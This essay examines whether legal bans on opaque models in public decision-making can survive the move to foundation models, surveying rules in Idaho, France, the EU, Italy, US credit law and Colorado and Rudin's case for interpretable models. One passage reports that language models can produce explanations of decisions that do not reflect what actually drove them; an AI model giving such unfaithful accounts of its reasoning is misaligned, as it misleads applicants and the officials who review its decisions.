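# Can a ban on uninterpretable models survive the move to foundation models?

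## What makes a model uninterpretable, and what foundation models changed

A ban on uninterpretable models forbids public bodies to buy or use opaque models for decisions about people. A model is any procedure that turns facts about a person into a score, a category or a recommendation. It is opaque if a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because it is secret, too complex, or both. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can trace how it produced each output. The usual examples are points scores and short decision trees, which reach a result through a few yes-or-no questions. Some laws, court rulings and procurement policies contain such bans, and most date from a time when a points score or a small tree was a realistic substitute for whatever the ban ruled out. The most capable systems are now large neural networks that public bodies buy from a few companies,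 and people disagree about what should happen to these bans.

In an invented case that illustrates the disagreement, someone applies to a local authority for home-care hours (paid help with washing, dressing and meals). The file gives a mobility rating of 3 out of 5, records that the applicant lives alone, and lists one hospital stay. The authority refuses the application, but the file should have listed two stays.

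Suppose the authority uses a points score that gives one point for each step of the mobility rating, two for living alone and two for each hospital stay, with an award at eight points or more. Anyone can add up the applicant's seven points and see that the refusal followed from the rule, and that the missing stay would have brought the total to nine. With an opaque model, neither the applicant nor the official can do that sum, so they cannot tell whether the missing stay changed the decision.

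### Secrecy, complexity and self-revision

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. If the authority had bought its points score from a company that treats the table of points as a trade secret, the applicant could not check the refusal, even if the arithmetic were easy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) examines the reasons decision-makers give for withholding a method. One example is New York City's school admissions lottery, which matches pupils to schools by priority rules and random numbers. Officials withhold the process from parents, citing trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system.

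Cofone and Strandburg think decision-makers overstate the danger of gaming. Disclosure seriously increases that danger only when three conditions hold. The criteria must be loose proxies for what the decision-maker wants to know, people must be able to change what is measured with effort and expense they find worthwhile, and the change must raise their score without making them more eligible. An applicant who learns that hospital stays count, for example, can hardly arrange one. Trade secrecy is meant to protect a developer's investment from competitors who would copy the product. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this rationale fails when a government builds its own system, and is weak when it commissions a bespoke one, because the contract price already pays for the development. The rationale is stronger when a public body buys an off-the-shelf product. Foundation models are mostly off-the-shelf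 products, so vendors' claims to secrecy are most plausible for the systems now in dispute.

Even when the owner discloses everything, a model can be too complex for anyone to follow. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates "glass-box" systems, whose learned rules an expert can inspect, from "black-box" systems, whose rules are hard even for experts to inspect. It classifies the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, as a glass-box system. The tool is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each variable a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability, so auditors can see which variables push a score up. Deep neural networks are black-box systems. The boundary is a matter of degree, because a regression with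 thousands of variables can also be too complex for a person to follow, as can a benefits system with thousands of intersecting hand-written rules. Knowing which technique a vendor used is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone can understand the resulting system.

Cofone and Strandburg also warn against exaggerating the problem of complexity. Even for the least readable model, a public body can disclose the characteristics of the training data, the main design choices and the error rates for different groups. These disclosures help with oversight of the system as a whole, but they do less for the home-care applicant, who wants to know why one application failed.

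Self-revision is a different problem, and it can affect even a simple model. Developers normally stop training a model once they judge it good enough, then put that fixed version to use. Some systems, however, keep adjusting themselves as new data comes in. Janneke Gerards explains in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023) that this keeps a model up to date but makes it easy to lose track of how it works. The EU's Court of Justice took up this worry in a 2022 ruling on the screening of air passengers. If the home-care score had revised itself in March so that a hospital stay earned one point instead of two, a table of points published in January would no longer describe the model in use.

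A contract clause or a court order can end secrecy, and archiving the model version used on the day of the decision deals with self-revision, but neither remedy makes the model less complex.

### How a neural network produces an output

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. The points score is nearly a network with a single unit. It multiplies the mobility rating by one, living alone (1 for yes) by two and the number of hospital stays by two, adds these to get seven, and compares the total with eight.

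A neural network differs from the points score in its scale and in where its weights come from. An official chose the weights in the points score, but a neural network's weights come from training. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples, and nobody picks the final values. As a result, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), even an expert will typically not know how the system identified a pattern, or what the pattern is.

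A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the main kind. Developers first train them to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text, then train them further on sample answers and human ratings so that they follow instructions. The user supplies a prompt, which might contain the authority's eligibility policy, the applicant's file and a request for a decision. The network converts the prompt into numbers, passes them through its layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A language model "refuses" the home-care application when the software picks the token for refusal over the token for approval.

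Some developers publish their weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. This ends one form of secrecy, lets an agency keep sensitive files on its own computers, and lets outsiders test the model as often as they like, but it doesn't explain the model's decisions. A weight in the points score applies to a named fact, whereas almost every weight in a large network connects one unnamed unit to another. No single weight corresponds to hospital stays, because their influence is spread over a great many weights that also help process everything else. An expert with the weights can repeat the calculation that ended in refusal and confirm that it happened, but still can't tell the reason for it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the number of weights and connections alone, arguing that even a person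 who fully understands the principles cannot examine the whole system.

Researchers have responded to this in two broad ways. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods that explain particular outputs from outside the network and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the network's inner parts.

### What changed for public bodies

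Agencies were using black-box models well before language models arrived, so complexity alone is not new. Rystrøm and colleagues class general-purpose systems, their term for applications of foundation models, as a subset of black-box systems. This subset is distinct because nobody trained the model for the task at hand. The same model can summarise a case file, draft a letter and rank applicants for home care, and only the last is plainly a decision about people. The wording of a ban on "the model" used for some purpose presupposes that the model has a particular purpose.

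Because foundation models are general-purpose, buyers are also tempted to skip local testing and rely on the developer's general test results. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside foundation models, was meant to guide business owners through local rules but wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

Language models can also work from free text. A points score needs an official to turn the file into ratings and counts, and the applicant can dispute each entry. A language model can take the case notes directly, so part of the judgment about what matters happens inside the model. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports how hard that judgment can be, in a study that used a language model to track progress on families' service plans from caseworkers' notes. In one case the parents were separated and the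 caseworker had become an unwilling mediator between them, and it was unclear whether notes of this work counted as relevant to the plan. Settling such questions took discretion grounded in social-work training. Free text could help or harm the home-care applicant. A visitor's note that the applicant was "back from hospital again" might make up for the missing entry, but no one could tell from the refusal whether the note had any effect.

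A foundation model also comes from outside the organisation that uses it. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, organisations typically developed and trained earlier black-box models themselves, and so controlled the data and design. With a foundation model, the developer controls both, and a cloud company often runs the hardware. Each party therefore has only partial control, and it is hard to tell where a bad outcome began. The supplier also decides when to replace the model. A language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed between releases, so it does not strictly revise itself, but new versions can have much the same effect. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* notes that developers may retrain a system within months or weeks, before reviewers have finished with the previous version.

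#### Different answers to the same question

A points score gives the same total every time for the same inputs, but a language model's output may vary. This is partly by design, because the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

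In practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers store such numbers with a limited count of digits. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250. Each addition may lose digits, so the order of additions matters. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches whose size varies with demand, and the batch size can change the order in which the machine adds numbers. One applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Engineers can remove this effect by keeping the order the same for every batch size, though this usually slows the service. Most users of a commercial service cannot do so themselves, and *M-GATE* (2026), a study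 of language-model performance across languages, points out that some reasoning models do not accept temperature zero at all. It adds that rounding reverses the outcome only where two tokens are almost equally probable.

How often this happens depends on the model and the task. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 questions distilled from real disputes to then-leading models at temperature zero, and found that a model sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, also at temperature zero. The verdicts varied on 10 of the 50 prompts, and two runs on the same prompt disagreed 6.4% of the time on average. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports more consistent results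 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which classified 774 cases eight times each and was unanimous on 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were between two neighbouring categories. None of these tasks is a benefits decision, and they differ too much to show a trend, but they do suggest that instability is more common in close calls, such as an applicant one point short of an award.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) is the nearest real parallel to the home-care case, and its results are less reassuring. It used assessments of people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. Language models compared households two at a time, and the results were combined into a priority list. The lists differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the rankings produced by the points-based questionnaires in actual use. For confidentiality, the study used only models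 that could be run locally, so the result does not carry over directly to the strongest commercial systems. The questionnaires are not a gold standard either, since critics say they are biased and oversimplify people's needs.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, distinguishes stability between runs from consistency within one. A model is inconsistent within a run if it places household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. To score consistency, the researchers divide the number of these loops by the largest number possible and subtract the result from one. Of three models, Llama was the most consistent and Qwen the most stable, so a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. When there are loops, a household's place in the queue depends partly on how the software happens to break them.

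#### Reasons that the model writes itself

A language model can also generate reasons for a decision on request, which a points score cannot. It produces them token by token, like any other text, and Rystrøm and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect the basis of the decision, however authoritative they sound. The degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output is called its faithfulness. Asked to justify the home-care refusal, the model might generate the explanation that a single hospital stay does not show sufficient need. This would point the applicant to the faulty entry, but if the hospital stay played no part in the refusal, the applicant could correct the file, apply again, and receive a second refusal with a different reason.

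### Four positions on the ban

Defenders of the ban want the authority to decide home-care applications only with a model whose steps people can retrace, such as the points score. Others would allow an opaque model if each decision came with an explanation, such as a statement that a second hospital stay would have changed the result. Advocates of testing and appeal would accept a model that nobody can read if the authority measured its errors, kept a record of what it considered, and gave the applicant access to someone who could reopen the case. Those hopeful about mechanistic interpretability would have experts examine the network itself to establish whether the hospital entry contributed to the refusal.

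## Existing rules that forbid or restrict opaque models

The plainest demand for a ban came from outside government, from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Its *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies* presented ten recommendations from the institute's 2017 report. The first was that agencies responsible for fields such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should stop using "black box" AI and algorithmic systems.

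The recommendation had no legal force, and it is milder than it sounds. The institute meant the unreviewed or unvalidated use of pre-trained models, of systems licensed from vendors and of processes that agencies built themselves. It asked that such systems be open, at a minimum, to public auditing, testing and review. A neural network that nobody can interpret would meet that minimum if outsiders were free to test it, so the text supports advocates of testing and appeal about as well as it supports defenders of the ban. One of the institute's examples was a lawsuit by Texas teachers whose school district had evaluated them with an algorithm. The teachers lacked access to the formula, which the vendor treated as a trade secret.

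The rules that bind decision-makers are narrower than a ban on uninterpretable models. Some restrict secrecy, some restrict models that revise themselves, and others limit complexity indirectly by requiring decision-makers to give reasons for their decisions.

### Rules against secrecy

Idaho has the clearest rule of this kind. Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, passed in 2019, governs pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. All documents, data and records used to build or validate a tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants may review all the calculations and data behind their own scores. Neither the builder nor the user of a tool may invoke trade secrecy to withhold this material in a court case.

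This statute does not limit how complex a model can be. A company could offer Idaho's courts a neural network with billions of weights as long as it published everything. Defendants could then see every calculation and still not learn the reason for their scores. In practice, the statute would still exclude most commercial foundation models, because their developers do not publish the training data.

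France arrived at a rule against secrecy through a constitutional challenge. Parliament had voted to let agencies take individual decisions on the sole basis of an algorithm, and a group of senators asked the country's constitutional court to strike the provision down. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld it, on three conditions:

- The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, communicate the algorithm's main characteristics.
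- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever decides the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, which include data about health.

The judges derived a ban from the duty to communicate how an algorithm works. If an agency cannot explain an algorithm without compromising a legally protected secret or interest, such as national defence or public security, it may not base any individual decision on that algorithm alone. A 2017 decree lists what the agency must provide on request, including the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting as applied to the person's situation. An authority that uses a points score can comply in one sentence, for example by stating that living alone counts for two points. The decree's drafters evidently had that sort of model in mind rather than a large neural network.

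The French ban applies only to decisions based solely on an algorithm, so an agency can avoid it by involving an official. The ban would not apply to the home-care applicant's case, because mobility ratings and hospital stays are health data, and a French authority would have to involve an official whichever model it used.

### Rules against self-revision

The senators also worried about algorithms that keep learning while in use. If an algorithm can revise its own rules, they argued, the agency no longer knows which rules it applied, and nobody can publish them in advance. The Conseil constitutionnel largely agreed. It held that the data controller, who is responsible for the processing, must keep control of the algorithm and its changes to be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. An agency may therefore not rely solely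 on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the data controller's control and validation.

The ruling's premise is broader than its conclusion. A duty to explain in detail how the algorithm handled one person's case would be hard to meet with a large neural network, even if its weights never changed. But the ruling applies the duty only to self-revision, the feature the senators had complained about.

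The EU's Court of Justice took a similar step four years later in its air-passenger ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022). Kuşkonmaz explains in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* that the case tested an EU directive on passenger name records, the booking information that states analyse to combat terrorism and serious crime. Under the directive, police units compare bookings with existing databases and with "pre-determined criteria". The European Commission, quoted on Verfassungsblog, describes these as search criteria drawn from past and ongoing investigations. Police use them to pick out passengers who fit an abstract profile, including people previously unknown to them.

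In paragraph 194 the Court held that the directive's word "pre-determined" rules out machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, particularly the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. Paragraph 195 adds an argument about remedies. The directive requires an official to review each match individually before the authorities act on it. The Court reasoned that because AI technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a given passenger. The official would then have little basis for the review. The passenger would also be unable to contest the match properly before a judge, especially as discriminatory, and so might lose the right to an effective remedy guaranteed by article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

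In paragraph 194 the Court forbids unsupervised change, while in paragraph 195 it objects to opacity, so whether the ruling covers a model with fixed weights is open to argument. A commentary on Verfassungsblog calls the passage "rather ambiguous" and takes it to mean that machine learning can set the criteria only under very strict conditions. Another Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) stresses that the Court wanted transparency before any lawsuit begins, because passengers have to know enough to decide whether to appeal. In a 2024 speech, *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, Biltgen, a judge of the Court, asks whether the case law calls for explaining the black box. The speech starts from the "increasing degree of blind trust" that such technologies require of users and of the people they affect.

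The French ban covers every kind of individual administrative decision, unless an official takes a real part in making it. The European ban covers only passenger screening, but it applies even though an official reviews every match.

### Rules that demand understandable reasons

A duty to explain can work as a conditional ban. If the law requires an accurate explanation and nobody can give one for a certain model, the decision-maker cannot lawfully use that model. The ban's strictness depends on what counts as an explanation and on the consequences of failing to give one.

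#### Italy

Italian judges have come closest to requiring an algorithm that ordinary people can understand. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, trace the case law to a 2015 school reform, under which the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. The regional administrative court for Lazio rejected the practice, holding that no algorithm could provide the procedural guarantees that Italian law requires. In April 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted automation for standardised procedures that involve verifiable data and no discretion. But it found that nobody could understand how this algorithm had distributed the posts, and that this defect alone was enough to invalidate the procedure.

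In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the Council of State set general conditions for automated decisions. An official must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it. The authority must guard against discrimination, disclose the source code, and explain how the software works so that ordinary citizens can understand it, because they have a right to "decipher its logic". The judges gave no weight to the software companies' claim of confidentiality. They held that a company that supplies tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

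The ministry's program followed rules that people had written, so someone could translate the rules in its source code into plain Italian. A neural network's source code describes only how to carry out the multiplications, so reading it does not make the network comprehensible. Galetta and D'Ancona remark that rule-based algorithms and machine learning raise quite different problems, and the 2019 judgment does not settle how an authority could make a neural network comprehensible. If an authority cannot do so, the judgment's logic points towards a prohibition.

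Italian legislators have since written much of this into statute. Article 30 of the 2023 public procurement code gives companies that deal with automated procedures in public contracts the right to know about them and to receive meaningful information on the logic involved. It also requires a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision". The article protects bidders, though according to Galetta and D'Ancona some scholars would extend its principles to everyone affected by automated administration. A general AI law of September 2025 requires public administrations to ensure that the people concerned know how an AI system works and that its use is traceable. It also leaves a human official solely responsible for the decision, but it doesn't limit how complex the system may be.

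#### American credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required creditors in the United States, including government agencies that lend, to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires creditors to give the principal reasons and to state them specifically. A lender may not simply reply that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

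The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to opaque models in two circulars. The first, of May 2022, stated that the law bars creditors from using complex algorithms if that means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. It also warned that post-hoc explanations, which separate methods produce after the fact, only approximate the model. It said lenders must be able to validate the approximation and noted that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. The second circular, of September 2023, told lenders not to simply choose the closest reason on a standard form. If an algorithm rejected an applicant because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

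For three years, an American regulator publicly interpreted a duty to explain as a conditional ban on complex models. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and Regulation B remain in force, so a lender that cannot state its principal reasons still breaks the law. But the withdrawal removed the Bureau's published view that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty and that approximate explanations need checking. Lenders now have more room to argue that a plausible post-hoc explanation is enough.

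#### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they face an adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk system. The act's high-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, so the home-care case would very likely qualify. The applicant could demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court read data protection law as providing one for some automated decisions.

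The wording of article 86 might allow an authority to describe the system's role by stating that a language model assessed the file and an official confirmed the result, and to give "one hospital stay, need not established" as the main element of the decision. The article does not expressly require the authority to show that the hospital stay affected the model's output. It also does not state that an authority unable to give an explanation must stop using the system, so it is best classed as a duty to explain, not a ban.

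The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to December 2027. The right in article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to help applicants much before then.

#### Colorado

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. After two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit, the state replaced it with a narrower one, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026 (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date on 20 November in *A view from DC* (2026).

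Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions in fields such as employment, housing, credit and public benefits. After an adverse decision, the organisation that used the tool has thirty days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. The person affected can ask which tool and version was used and what kinds of data it used, have factual errors corrected, and request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. But the law does not require anyone to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

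The act exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. A caseworker could therefore have a chatbot summarise the home-care file without triggering any of these duties, even if the summary left out the second hospital stay. The act also may not cover county offices. It includes public benefits in its list of fields, but the duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", which fits a private contractor better than a county office.

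The act requires a description of the tool's role but not reasons for the outcome. The requirement to give reasons comes from the rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires an organisation to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome specifically and accurately, and to disclose any score it used. An organisation does not comply with the law if it is "not able to accurately explain the principal reason(s)" why the tool influenced the decision as it did. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, advice to employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips, says that employers will not be able to use a tool for employment decisions in the state if the vendor cannot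 produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. The draft matches the Bureau's reading of credit law, but it puts the requirement in the text of a rule and applies it to many more kinds of decision.

The draft requires accurate reasons but little detail. One of its examples of a sufficiently specific reason is that the outcome was based on "the applicant’s health condition information". A home-care applicant given that reason would not learn that their file was missing a hospital stay, and would have to request their data and find the error themselves. An organisation may also withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it is doing so.

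How much of this will survive is uncertain. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that several provisions still went beyond the statute and asked that no duty under the rules begin until at least twelve months after their final publication. The department kept the January date but announced that it would concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". It would probably give low priority to a user of an opaque model who tries honestly to explain it but gets the reasons wrong.

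### How many of the rules forbid complexity

The table sorts the texts by what they target and how strongly, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Opacity it targets | Strength | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute, first recommendation | Lack of outside review | Call for a ban, with auditing and testing as the minimum | Never binding |
| Idaho Code, section 19-1910 | Secrecy | Outright ban on secret pretrial tools | In force since 2019 |
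| Conseil constitutionnel, 2018-765 DC | Secrecy and self-revision | Outright ban, where the algorithm is the sole basis | In force since 2018 |
| *Ligue des droits humains* | Self-revision | Outright ban, in passenger screening | In force since 2022 |
| Italian Council of State, 8472/2019 | Secrecy and incomprehensibility | Conditional ban | Leading case |
| Italian procurement code, article 30 | Secrecy and incomprehensibility | Conditional ban, in public contracts | In force since 2023 |
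| US credit law | Lack of specific reasons | Conditional ban | In force; circulars withdrawn in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, article 86 | Lack of explanation | Duty to explain | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Lack of explanation | Duty to explain; conditional ban in the draft rules | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

None of the nine forbids complexity as such. No legislature or court among them has limited the number of variables or weights in a model, or required an agency to choose a points score over a neural network. The American federal rules for buying language models, under which agencies ask vendors for documentation, contain no such limit or requirement either. The outright bans cover secrecy and self-revision, so a determined vendor can comply by publishing its files and freezing its weights.

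Complexity matters under the conditional bans, where the outcome depends on how much a review body expects of an explanation. If "health condition information" is enough, almost any model passes. If the explanation must give the reasons that actually produced the output, and someone must be able to verify them, a large neural network may well fail. Defenders of a ban on complexity therefore cannot rely on existing law alone. They have to argue that only a readable model can meet the stricter standard, or that public bodies should use readable models for some other reason.

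## The case for keeping the ban and using only readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that nobody should rely on explanations of opaque models when the stakes are high, and that opaque models are seldom more accurate. If both claims are right, a public body that gives up opaque models can defend the reasons for its decisions and loses very little accuracy.

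### Why Rudin distrusts separate explanations

A post-hoc explanation often comes from a surrogate, a second and simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the surrogate matched the opaque model perfectly, the authority could discard the opaque model and decide with the surrogate. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong wherever the two models differ, so a surrogate that agrees with the opaque model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%.

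Agreement between the two models can be more misleading than a visible mismatch, because they can reach the same result from different facts. Rudin's example is a model that forecasts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so a surrogate could match the forecasts closely with a rule about race, even though the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to forecast reoffending. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores, then concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

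In *The Right to a Glass Box*, a law review article on criminal justice, Garrett and Rudin (2024) add that explanations tend to be wrong in close cases, where people most need them. A home-care applicant who narrowly misses an award is in that position.

The argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model, because a narrower statement can be exactly true. If the authority reruns its model with two hospital stays instead of one and gets an award, it has shown that the missing stay mattered. Rudin's main complaint about such counterfactual explanations is that there are usually several, and the one given may not be the change the person could make most easily. That is a problem for someone planning a new application, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a mistake decided the last one. That person still has to suspect the mistake and rely on the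 authority to run the test.

### Points scores

An official picked the weights in the first version of the home-care score. Suppose the authority now has a learning algorithm choose them, using records of how past applicants coped without help. The new score gives two points for each level of the mobility rating, three for living alone and two for each hospital stay. An applicant needs 12 points to be awarded care.

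| Entry | Points | File as it stood | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility rating of 3 | 2 per level | 6 | 6 |
| Lives alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hospital stays | 2 per stay | 2 (one stay) | 4 (two stays) |
| Total | 12 needed | 11 | 13 |

The refusal letter can print the first three columns. The applicant knows how often they have been in hospital, sees two points where there should be four, and can work out that the correct total is 13. They don't need an expert or access to the software, and it doesn't matter to them that an algorithm chose the weights. In Gulan's interview *Opening the Black Box*, Rudin makes the same point about loans, saying that a borrower who can follow the model may notice that the lender used incorrect data.

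A short form is also less likely to contain a mistake. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. At the same rate, about 3% of three-entry home-care forms would contain one.

American courts already use scores this simple. Garrett and Rudin print the whole formula that New Mexico used to estimate whether a defendant would commit a new crime before trial. It has seven items and a maximum of 13 points. A charge already pending at the time of the offence adds three points, and being 22 or younger adds two. The formula omits the crime the defendant has just been arrested for, which may surprise a judge, but the judge can see the omission and weigh that crime separately. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

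### Rule lists, trees and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits decides the case. A decision tree is similar, but its questions branch. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, present an algorithm called CORELS that builds such lists. From Florida court data it produced this one, which forecasts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

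- If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

A 30-year-old with five prior offences fits neither of the first two rules and meets the third.

The list looks like something a clerk might have jotted down, but finding it is a hard computing problem. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

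error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The number of possible lists is astronomical, so CORELS calculates limits on how good any list with a certain beginning could be, and discards whole families of lists without trying them. When it stops, it can certify that no other list made from the same candidate conditions does better on the training data. Older methods chose one condition at a time and never reconsidered. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would do, and comparisons with such methods have given readable models a worse reputation than they deserve.

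Generalized additive models are more flexible. They have the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the outcome, for example 1 if a person is arrested again and 0 if not. E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability p of a yes. The x's are the inputs, and b is a starting value. Each f is a curve that turns one input into a contribution to the total. The function g converts p to a scale on which contributions add up, usually the log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

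A points score is the special case in which each f gives a whole number of points. Rudin reproduces one, also built by an algorithm, that predicts arrest within three years of release. Each of its five items adds or subtracts one point. A total of 1 means a 50.0% risk of arrest, 2 means 73.1%, 3 means 88.1% and 4 means 95.3%. Each point adds one to the log odds, but the fourth point raises the probability much less than the second.

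People can read each term of an additive model alone because it takes only one input. If a second hospital stay adds two to the total, it does so for every applicant, whatever their age or mobility, and a single graph shows the full effect of hospital stays. In a neural network, the effect of a stay can depend on every other entry in the file. Because its terms can be curves, an additive model can also fit patterns that a straight line can't. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the example of age. The risk of reoffending falls as people get older and then levels off, but a linear model has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for each year of age.

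### The Rashomon set

Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy usually requires complexity. In the same paper, he observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin uses this effect to argue against Breiman's claim about complexity.

The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen family whose error is within a small amount ε of the best model's. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) leaves the choice of ε to the practitioner. If the best model errs on 33% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every model in the family that errs on 34% or fewer. The two home-care scores could easily belong to the same set. Both lead to a refusal on the applicant's faulty file and an award on the corrected one. They give different results for someone with a mobility rating of 2 who lives alone and has had two hospital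 stays. That person gets 8 points and an award under the first score, but 11 points and a refusal under the second.

Rudin argues that if a set of similarly accurate models is large and varied, some of them are probably simple, or close enough to a simple model that the simple one would perform about as well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under certain assumptions, chiefly that the family of simple models can closely approximate members of the complex family.

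Noise is the reason to expect large sets of models that perform about equally well. In a noisy problem, people with identical files can have different outcomes, as when one of two similar defendants happens to find a job. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how this can lead to simpler models. Noise makes outcomes more variable, so a flexible model fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new cases. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler family of models. A larger share of that family performs about as well as its best member, and with so many good models to choose from, an even simpler one may be among them.

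*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument particularly to noisy problems with tabular data, meaning data that fits in a table of named columns. Rudin accepts that huge neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and counts these as problems without noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. The argument also requires an outcome to predict. If a home-care score only states the authority's policy on who should get help, there is no outcome for an opaque model to predict more accurately, so the authority loses no accuracy by writing its policy down.

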